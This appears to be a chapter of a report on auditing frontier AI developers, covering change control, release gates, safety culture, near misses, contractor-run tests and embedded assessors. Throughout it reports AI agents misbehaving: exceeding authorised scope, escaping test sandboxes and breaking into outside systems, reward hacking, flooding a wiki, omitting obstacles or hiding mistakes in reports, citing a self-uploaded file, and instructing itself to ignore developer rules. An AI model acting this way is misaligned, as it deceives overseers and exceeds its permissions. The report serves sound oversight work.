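Anthropic reported on 12 September that it had mitigated all the causes, and it closed the incident on 17 September, according to its *Model output quality* (2025). It said it had developed more sensitive tests and would run quality tests continuously on the live service. The company has since tightened its rules for evaluations and delayed a pretraining step to strengthen safety, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), but these changes address other dangers. An auditor would still need to check that the tests promised in 2025 cover every group of servers. The faults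 of that summer only made answers worse, but a similar one could switch off a safety filter for one group while the others passed every test.

### Why a change can invalidate earlier tests

Change control means recording, assessing, testing and approving each change before it takes effect, and keeping a way to reverse it. It matters to AI developers because each test result applies to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and hardware.

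| Change | Why an earlier result may no longer apply | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or more training | The model behaves differently, and its monitor may still suit the old one, as the FRAM analysis warned | The model's behaviour, and the monitor's ability to catch its mistakes |
| New system prompt | Different instructions affect every conversation | Behaviour with the exact new wording |
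| New tool permission | A mistake that was only text can now become an action | Actions at and beyond the permitted limits |
| New hardware route | The same model may calculate differently, or a filter may be missing | The same questions through every route |
| New limits on what the model refuses | The model may answer dangerous requests or reject ordinary ones | Both kinds of request |

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026 in two versions, Astra and Sol. In early tests, both were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules, and OpenAI adjusted what they refuse, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The order of tests and changes matters, so an auditor would ask which published results came from the adjusted models and which tests staff repeated after the adjustment.

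Developers can't repeat a full assessment after every edit, so they need a rule for deciding which changes are important. In its governance framework, OpenAI says that where EU law applies, it will update a model's risk report if something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. Its examples include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities and new integrations that materially increase risk. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

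Somebody has to recognise a material change in advance, which is difficult. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, and Anthropic considered its change to traffic sharing routine. An auditor should therefore sample the changes that staff classed as minor, and ask who classed them and on what evidence. The auditor should sample emergency changes separately. OpenAI's staff changed ChatGPT's system prompt within hours to reduce sycophancy, and a similar hurried edit could introduce a fault just as quickly.

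### Tracing one change from request to live service

Suppose a company lets its customer-service assistant issue refunds. To trace this change, the auditor follows it through the records and then checks the live system.

1. On 3 March the product team requests refunds of up to $50 without human approval.
2. On 4 March a safety engineer decides that the old tests are not enough, because the assistant could previously only recommend a refund.
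3. On 6 March staff test the assistant with version 12 of its system prompt. It refuses every request above $50, and the refund software blocks larger payments as well.
4. On 7 March a manager approves the change on the basis of that test.
5. On 10 March the permission goes live. Another team releases version 13 of the prompt the same day, with an instruction to avoid arguments with customers.
6. On 20 March the auditor uses test accounts to ask for a $60 refund through each of three hardware routes. Two routes block the payment. The third still runs older refund software without a limit, and it pays.

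The test report and the approval are genuine, but neither covers the combination that customers are using. The auditor finds this by comparing the tested versions with the live ones. Comparing digital fingerprints is more reliable than comparing version names, because a fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file and almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file.

The auditor should also trace some changes backwards, by picking a live setting at random and looking for the request that led to it, because a forward trace cannot find a change that nobody requested. The auditor should then time staff as they reverse a change. Restoring the old GPT-4o took about a day, while Anthropic began deploying its routing correction on 4 September and completed the rollout on its own platform by 16 September.

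### OpenAI's reviews in 2026 and the withheld model

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes a gate at each of three stages: research in sandboxes, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment to customers. OpenAI says it evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage. During training, when it is less sure how the model will behave, it relies most on isolation and monitoring, and later it relies more on the model's alignment and system-level controls.

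The review before a model's internal release needs as much scrutiny as the review before its public release. Employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's summary. OpenAI says it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. An auditor could test this claim by comparing a list of those deployments with the monitoring records, and could also check whether any employee used a model before its review was complete.

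On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it told users about the work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). These are behaviour problems, so the decision fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update.

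It is good evidence that the gate can stop a major model, at least when the company is under intense scrutiny, but weaker evidence about quieter launches. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Sampling past warnings would be a fair way to test both the state's unproven allegation and the company's claim.

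OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A similar problem was one of the reasons OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1. The published comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be better than GPT-6.1. Infobae reports that OpenAI is investigating the omissions. An auditor would ask for all three models' scores on the same test, the score required for release, and the date staff set that requirement. If the requirement changed between September and November, someone should have recorded why.

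The auditor should also ask whether OpenAI's employees still use GPT-6.1 Astra and what permissions it has. According to Exame, Anthropic has acknowledged that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate its risks.

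## How do auditors examine the organisation itself?

A developer can have good tests and a strict release gate and still launch a dangerous model if the person who noticed the danger could not get anyone to act. Auditors therefore also look at how people in the company work and make decisions, which is routine in older industries. According to *Auditing of AI* (2024), workplace safety audits use both checklists and interviews, mainly to assess and improve an organisation's safety culture. Safety culture is, broadly, how an organisation and its members deal with safety concerns. *Affirmative safety* (2024) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency's assessments in the nuclear industry cover leaders' commitment, training, communication, reporting systems and the allocation of resources. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments of frontier AI in December 2025, they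 found comparatively little attention to such matters.

| Subject | Possible written policy | What the auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Named owners | The safety team maintains the monitor | Whether one person accepts that job, and who covers for them |
| Authority to stop work | The head of safety can pause any training run | When this last happened, and how colleagues reacted |
| Staffing of reviews | A person reviews every serious alert | How many alerts arrive each week, and how many reviewers clear |
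| Release pressure | Safety comes before the schedule | Whether late tests moved the launch date or became shorter |
| Accumulated exceptions | Security staff may grant temporary exceptions | What all the current exceptions allow in combination |
| Route of warnings | Staff report concerns to their managers | Whether past warnings reached someone who could stop the work |

Auditors should check early who is responsible for each important task, because the public record doesn't show who is responsible for several of them, including pausing a model. They should also review exceptions together, since one may let an agent work outside its sandbox while another exempts it from live monitoring. Each exception could be sensible on its own, but an agent with both could work outside its sandbox without live monitoring.

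Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a staffing problem. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated tools flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each one, and faults appeared faster than staff could remove or fix them. An auditor could not have learned this from a policy that required human review.

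### Interviews, old alerts and ordinary work

Interviews work best when the auditor asks people at several levels about the same specific events. General questions such as "Does your company take safety seriously?" are less useful because almost everyone will answer yes. The auditor can instead ask an engineer about the last time they wanted to delay something, then ask their manager and an executive what they heard about it. If the engineer remembers a serious warning and the executive remembers a minor technical question, the auditor should find out where the message changed.

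The auditor should choose interviewees from a full staff list and include people who have left the safety team. If only three people run a monitor, removing their names from a quotation won't keep the speaker anonymous. The auditor can instead use the interview as a lead and report only what the records confirm.

One way to test the records is to follow a single old alert, taken from the monitor's raw log. The company's incident file is a poor source because it contains only the alerts that somebody took seriously. Suppose the auditor picks one from May:

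1. At 02:10 on 4 May the monitor flags an agent for using a password its task did not require.
2. At 09:30 an engineer closes the alert with the note "known behaviour".
3. The auditor searches for that note and finds it on 31 other alerts, going back to January.
4. In January an engineer had investigated properly. The password opened only a test database, so the behaviour was harmless.
5. In March another team gave the same password access to customer records. None of the people who closed the later alerts knew.

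The engineer on duty in May was following an explanation that had once been correct. The latent condition is that nobody was required to check whether it was still correct.

Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false positives, which left faulty environments in use for longer. An auditor can estimate how many dismissals were wrong by having a second reviewer judge a random sample of the dismissed alerts. If 9 of 60 sampled dismissals are wrong, about 60 of all 400 probably are, although with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 105.

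The auditor should also watch people work. If a release checklist has 12 steps and staff complete seven, they may be cutting corners, or the other five may refer to software the company no longer uses. Skipping obsolete steps is reasonable, but it is still a problem because people who are used to skipping five steps may find it easier to skip a sixth. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to compare practice with policy in engagements that last months, and warn that an audit of a few weeks cannot detect differences between the two.

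### Testing a pause order

An organisational drill tests whether people obey an order to stop a training run, whereas a technical test can show how quickly the run stops once someone enters the command. Suppose a developer's policy allows the safety engineer on duty to pause any run. The auditor arranges a drill with one executive, using a run that can resume from a saved copy with little lost work. At 18:00 on a Friday the engineer gives the order. The operator wants a director to confirm it, but the director is on a plane, and the run does not stop until 20:40. The command itself takes less than a minute. The delay arose because the operator did not believe the engineer had the authority, so a faster stop button would not fix it.

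The auditor could repeat the drill while the engineer is on leave, and check whether another team restarts the run without asking. The auditor could also follow what happens to the person who gave the order. If colleagues complain in that person's next performance review about the lost time, others will hesitate to give the same order.

Drills are designed to cost little, so they can't show whether anyone would stop an expensive run just before a launch. Real stoppages are better evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July its staff found signs that models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests,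 and that the company stopped all such tests the same day.

Somebody at Anthropic can evidently stop costly work. An auditor would still ask who ordered each stop, how senior they were, and whether anyone had asked for a stop earlier and been refused. Kroll and colleagues describe a safety culture as one that permits a junior pilot to override a senior one when safety demands it. A company where only the chief executive ever stops work doesn't fit that description.

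### Normalisation of deviance

People can also stop seeing a danger as a danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, but engineers found damage after a flight in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that the joint had enough safety margin, and kept flying. When damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, until engineers and managers treated it as an acceptable risk.

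Vaughan's explanation poses a problem for auditors because it doesn't depend on people breaking rules. NASA's staff documented the damage and took it through the required reviews, so an auditor checking compliance in 1985 would have found careful records. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold, but managers pressed them for proof that it was unsafe and then overruled them.

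An auditor can look for the same process at an AI developer by listing, in date order, every decision to accept a particular fault. Suppose reviewers accepted a monitor that missed 2% of planted harmful actions in January, 4% in April and 7% in August, each time because the figure was "close to the previous result". No single decision looks reckless, but the company has more than tripled the miss rate it tolerates without deciding to. The auditor should ask what figure would have been unacceptable, and whether anyone wrote it down before seeing the result.

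OpenAI's handling of its "wiki incident" may be a real case of staff growing less concerned about a repeated failure. In September 2026 outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German software wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. The company later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Resemblance to an earlier case is a reasonable ground for not publishing the same finding twice, but not for worrying less, because repetition suggests that the earlier response didn't work. An auditor would need OpenAI's internal records to learn whether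 staff had also stopped worrying.

### Can anyone measure a safety culture?

Brundage and colleagues point auditors to a scale of safety cultures that runs from pathological to generative. The sociologist Ron Westrum originated the scale, classifying organisations by how they handle information, especially bad news. Patrick Hudson, one of the psychologists behind Tripod, helped expand it to five levels. The example in the table is invented.

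| Level | What happens when an engineer reports that a monitor misses some harmful actions |
|---|---|
| Pathological | A manager tells the engineer to drop the subject |
| Reactive | Nobody acts until the gap causes an incident |
| Calculative | A team gives the report a risk score and adds it to a long queue |
| Proactive | Staff close the gap and check other monitors for similar ones |
| Generative | Staff at every level already look for such gaps, and managers want to hear about them |

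The calculative level is the easiest to overrate, because it produces the most documents.

Culture is hard to measure and easy to stage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated risk culture from companies' published statements. On one item, xAI scored 50%, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", and Anthropic scored the same. Google DeepMind scored 10% because its framework lacked substantial commitments from leaders. A company could quickly raise such a score by editing a document, and the score could not settle California's allegations about OpenAI's culture. Interviews are harder to stage, but managers can coach staff for those too. Companies would be more tempted to stage their culture if governments required high scores on independent assessments of it, as *Affirmative safety* suggests.

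Auditors need to examine an organisation's own culture because it can be worse than its industry's reputation suggests. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that Boeing's culture encouraged irresponsible decisions and unsafe designs, although aviation as a whole was known for taking safety seriously.

An auditor can assess culture indirectly by looking at what people did when safety conflicted with other goals, using records they made before they knew anyone would check. To fake a history of delayed launches and properly investigated alerts, a company would have to alter months of messages, logs and code changes so that they all agreed. The result should be a specific finding, such as "three of 12 warnings got no answer", rather than a mark out of ten. I think this method mostly guards against faked evidence, but it is better at detecting a bad culture than confirming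 a good one, because a company that has never faced hard choices will have no record of how it makes them.

Kroll and colleagues argue that culture affects which safety actions people see as legitimate, but doesn't ensure that anyone carries them out. An organisation with a good culture, where staff speak freely, can still have a broken monitor. Kroll and colleagues also describe involving critics and "pathological thinkers", people who dwell on the worst case, during development. An auditor can ask who has that role in release reviews and whether those people have ever changed a decision.

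### Near misses and what their number means

Near-miss reports give the auditor specific events to examine. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments or fabricating results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed models and non-public information to the wider assessment. But most of the incidents came from public reports, and companies shared only two, anonymously. METR warns in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe ones.

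The 44 incidents can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents attempted. The total also leaves out any incidents at developers that don't look for them or publish them. An auditor can learn more by checking whether the developer's current safeguards would have caught each incident. METR's four severity levels help with this because they reflect how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent.

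A rising count may be good news. Suppose a developer had 200 near misses last year and staff reported 10% of them, which makes 20 reports. This year it has 120 near misses and staff report half, which makes 60. The number of reports has tripled while the number of near misses has fallen by 40%. To tell better reporting from worse safety, an auditor could:

- plant some harmless incidents each quarter and count how many staff report
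- compare the reports with alerts from an automatic detector that nobody has changed
- divide the number of incidents by the hours that agents worked
- check whether the extra reports describe trivial events or serious ones.

Anthropic's own count of incidents rose because it searched more thoroughly. In July it searched 141,006 test runs and announced three incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, which dated from January, before the other three. The first search, which left out some of the relevant transcripts, had missed it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

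People also report more problems if they don't expect to be punished for it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* recommends a "just culture", an idea associated with safety researcher and pilot Sidney Dekker, which tries to balance accountability with openness about mistakes. This usually means that staff can admit an honest error without punishment but still answer for reckless conduct. An auditor can compare the careers of people who reported problems with those of similar colleagues who did not.

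OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour on 16 September 2026, after the criticism over the wiki. Employees flag possible cases, and senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI intends to report some cases before it can fully explain them. It published six cases at the start. In the earliest, from October 2025, a model that could not find a source uploaded a file of its own and tried to cite it. In another, from August 2026, an unreleased version of GPT-6 Astra gave itself instructions to ignore its developer's rules. In other cases, models hid mistakes from users or used outside websites to share information.

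OpenAI cautioned that the six published cases do not show how often such behaviour occurs or how severe it can be. The larger problem for an auditor is that the company chooses which cases to publish, and in September it had not yet developed objective criteria for choosing. The auditor should ask for every case that employees flagged, including those that leaders rejected, and compare the reasons for each decision. If leaders rejected most of the embarrassing cases, the published ones are a misleading sample.

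Legal reporting duties won't fill the gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the EU's code of practice requires reports within five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to people, property or the environment. Thousands of agents' posts on an abandoned wiki don't clearly fit either category.

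### One contractor behind several incidents

Auditors also have to examine the contractors that developers hire to run some of their tests. In the summer of 2026, three developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests run with the same firm, Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names them as Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Press accounts sometimes mix these cases with others from the same weeks. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* groups them with the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this breach happened during the company's internal evaluations.

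| Case | Who ran the test environment | How the model reached outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four incidents | Irregular | A misconfiguration left the internet open |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular | The same fault, according to Irregular |
| OpenAI, case reported on 4 August | Irregular | A misconfiguration, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | Models got around the controls that isolated them |
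| Anthropic's Mythos 5, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | The institute | Testers had deliberately allowed internet access |

ComplexDiscovery confirms that Irregular operated the environments in the Meta case and the separate OpenAI case. Anthropic named Irregular in connection with its first three incidents and later wrote that the same partner had built all four tests.

This was a common-cause failure across competing companies. Each had its own staff and policies, but they all depended on one contractor's network settings. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and neither company knew that this was false. It later acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. An auditor could have tested that layer in minutes by trying to reach an outside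 server from inside the environment before any model ran there. The auditor could also usefully have asked staff at both companies whose job it was to run this test.

The office of US Representative Casar criticised Anthropic because an incident in April went undetected for roughly three months, until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic had reviewed only a sample of transcripts from such tests after they finished. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything either.

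Irregular has declined to tell reporters whether the fault affected other clients, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. An auditor who works for one developer may have no right to question its contractors. The developer's contracts should therefore give auditors access to each contractor's settings and logs, and require the contractor to tell all its clients about a fault found in work for any one client.

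### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's account of 31 August describes changes made before and after it discovered the incidents. In April its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. During the freeze on training environments, staff flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults and reinstated them only after repairs. Despite this serious commitment of people and time, Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. An auditor who saw 150 engineers working on security might easily have made the mistake of assuming that someone was checking those firms.

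After discovering the incidents, Anthropic moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and added a live monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices:

- Keep the environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
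- Have the model look for ways out beforehand, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible one often look elsewhere.
- State in the instructions which systems the model may and may not touch.
- Monitor the model live, and end the test if it goes outside those limits.

Anthropic resumed outside tests with these practices in place. An auditor would ask for the verification record from each test since then, and visit at least one contractor to watch staff carry out the check. The auditor should also follow up on the engineers who moved in April. Anthropic set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its earlier work, and most teams had met them by early summer. The auditor would ask which teams had not, whether their engineers went back anyway, and who took over the security work when the other teams left it.

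## Who carries out the audit, and what must they be allowed to see?

Whoever reads a grader's input, times a pause order or visits a contractor needs permission. That person could be one of the developer's internal auditors, an assessor hired for a particular job, an embedded assessor (an outsider who works inside the company with access to non-public systems and staff) or a regulator. The table compares them in general terms.

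| Who | Knowledge of the developer | Independence | Access | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Deep, and growing over years | They report to the board, but the company employs them | Potentially everything | Usually none, because findings go to the board |
| Contracted assessors | Limited to the job | They have another employer, but the developer chooses them | Whatever the contract lists | Whatever the contract allows |
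| Embedded assessors | Growing with time inside | They have another employer, but may grow close to the staff | From selected records to nearly everything an employee sees | From a short summary to full reports without prior approval |
| Regulators | Often thin without technical staff | Strong towards the company, weaker towards politicians | Whatever the law lets them demand | Set by law, with limits on confidential material |

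Internal auditors could find more than other auditors, but they could tell fewer people what they found. A regulator may have the power to demand a document without knowing that it exists.

### Internal audit

An internal audit function checks a company's governance, risk management and controls, and reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out four choices for a developer setting one up: what to audit, who does the work, how often, and what the auditors can see.

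Auditors can examine models, the systems around them, or governance. Findings about models are the most expensive to obtain and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheaper and their findings last longer, but good paperwork can hide technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures, but attackers exploited known vulnerabilities it had left unpatched. Internal auditors could guard against this by following one safeguard through all three layers. For a monitor, they would check whether it recognises the current model's harmful actions, whether it receives every agent's activity, and who must act on its warnings.

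The company can employ the auditors itself, outsource the work or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues consider a combination the most flexible option, with an internal chief audit executive bringing in outside specialists. Only employees then need to see the most sensitive material. Auditors recruited from a safety team could end up checking controls they helped design, so they need to wait for a time before auditing those controls. The argument for a combination is based mainly on professional standards and experience in other industries, which may not apply to frontier AI.

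Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an interval of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so three models could appear between one annual audit and the next. They suggest keeping the annual cycle for governance and adding automated checks for controls that change quickly, such as logging. After an incident, auditors can also do a limited review in six to eight weeks. More frequent audits cost more in auditors' salaries and take time from the safety staff who have to answer the questions.

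Gomez and colleagues sort the information that auditors need into four types, and the most sensitive is technical information.

| Type | Examples | What auditors cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | Who is supposed to make each decision |
| Procedural | Procedures, system documentation | Whether the controls have a sound design |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether people follow the procedures |
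| Technical | Logs, test results, model weights | Whether the technical controls work |

"Technical" covers very different kinds of material. Developers have good reason to restrict access to a model's weights, because a thief who had them could run the model. But an auditor does not need the weights to find a faulty grader, an expired approval or a gap in the logs, so the case for restricting weights is a poor reason to withhold the graders' code.

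Even when an internal audit is well designed, outsiders must trust the company's report on itself. The audit also depends on a board that is willing to act on bad news.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At higher levels, auditors have more time and access, and take fewer of the company's statements on trust.

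| Level | Duration | Access | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through a software interface, plus some internal documents and interviews | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | At least several months | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, safety cases, decision records, and staff in several departments | Faults in systems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment |
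| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | All models including their internals, training data, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

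Many of the latent conditions described in earlier sections would be invisible at AAL-1. An auditor who tests a finished model through an interface sees neither the grader used to train it nor the alerts that engineers closed as "known behaviour". If the developer's policy requires a person to review every serious alert, an AAL-1 auditor largely has to trust that these reviews happen.

An auditor at AAL-2 could find these faults, but only in the places they sampled. Suppose a developer runs 50 internal agents and one has a dangerous exception to its permissions. An auditor who examines ten at random has an 80% chance of missing it. Choosing the agents with the widest permissions would make finding it more likely, provided the developer's list is complete. Brundage and colleagues describe a related mistake, "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a company's best-known product and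 miss a riskier internal tool.

The step from AAL-3 to AAL-4 mostly adds protection against deceit. That could matter greatly for an agreement between rival governments, but much less for latent conditions, which often persist without anyone hiding them. For example, Anthropic and its contractor both believed that their test environment had no internet connection. A much less costly audit that included that environment could have corrected them.

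In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was infeasible at the time. They estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year, but they called these estimates very uncertain.

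### METR inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic grew from a narrow technical exercise into something closer to AAL-3. Early in 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents, and METR reports that the attacks exposed several new vulnerabilities. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to give them access similar to what its employees have.

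On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that this access is broadly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. These conversations are particularly useful for finding latent conditions, because a casual remark may be the first sign that nobody is responsible for a task.

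METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR may describe the kind of material removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

METR was the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers when the company announced the arrangement. Like METR, evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, but they get less information. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A reader who sees that a model had "independent evaluation" should therefore find out which tier the evaluator was in.

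The arrangement still falls short of AAL-3, under which a lead auditor stays for years and has the authority to examine any system or decision. Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

The summer review of OpenAI's monitoring was a small first trial of embedded assessors, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but worked under escort on devices that never left the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers had no right to disclose the redactions independently.

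In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access, but the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November are narrower. The table combines details from thezvi and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months, with agreed models, periods and questions |
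| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed; the two sides were still discussing a second assessment, of monitoring |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of the alignment tests that follow training | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

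These are worthwhile subjects, but thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A missing rule about repeat tests, or a manager who overrules warnings before a launch, could fall outside all four agreements. Transluce may come closest to checking this in early 2027, when it hopes to study how test results affect release decisions.

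Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how an assessor's terms can affect what it finds. OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An employee who knows about a neglected alert may therefore never be authorised to speak to Apollo.

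Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Requiring independent evidence is sensible, since memories are unreliable and a quotation can identify its source. The restriction becomes a serious problem if OpenAI also withholds the records Apollo would need. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which the researchers in the summer trial could not do.

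In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, disclosed that OpenAI had limited the assessment to one part of a single model's training. A member of OpenAI's technical staff replied that this part was the complete training run of a frontier model called GPT-Next, according to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026). The security group Nightingale wrote that the access was insufficient and Apollo might be unable to reach a conclusion. On 3 December OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, responded that the company was committed to safety.

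Both descriptions of the scope may be accurate, since a complete run can still be a small part of what Apollo set out to assess. Apollo planned to examine four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests did not provoke it, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. Records of one run could support the first claim for one model, but could not show how other models had behaved in internal use.

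Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Apollo could apply this rule to each claim separately, marking a claim as unsupported if Apollo lacked the evidence to test it. Readers should not count an inconclusive assessment as a pass.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside assessors depend on employees who feel safe talking to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, reported in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the company accused three unnamed people of mishandling sensitive information outside established procedures.

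Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had disclosed or when. He believed the real reason was that he had repeatedly warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). The researchers' open letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

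OpenAI rejected this account on 9 October. Its research leaders wrote, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to embedding outside assessors. They gave no details of the breach, citing the privacy of employment matters.

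The public statements do not show who is right. A company can dismiss people for a genuine breach and still frighten their colleagues, especially if it doesn't explain what was and wasn't allowed. Wang warned that the remaining staff would learn to avoid outside safety groups.

An auditor could investigate both possibilities. OpenAI's investigation records should show which rule each person broke and whether the company had enforced it against others. Anonymous interviews could show whether staff now share less with assessors. To prevent a similar dispute, a developer could give each employee who works with an assessor a written list of what they may share, and name someone who must decide unclear cases within a day.

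### Can outside assessors stay independent?

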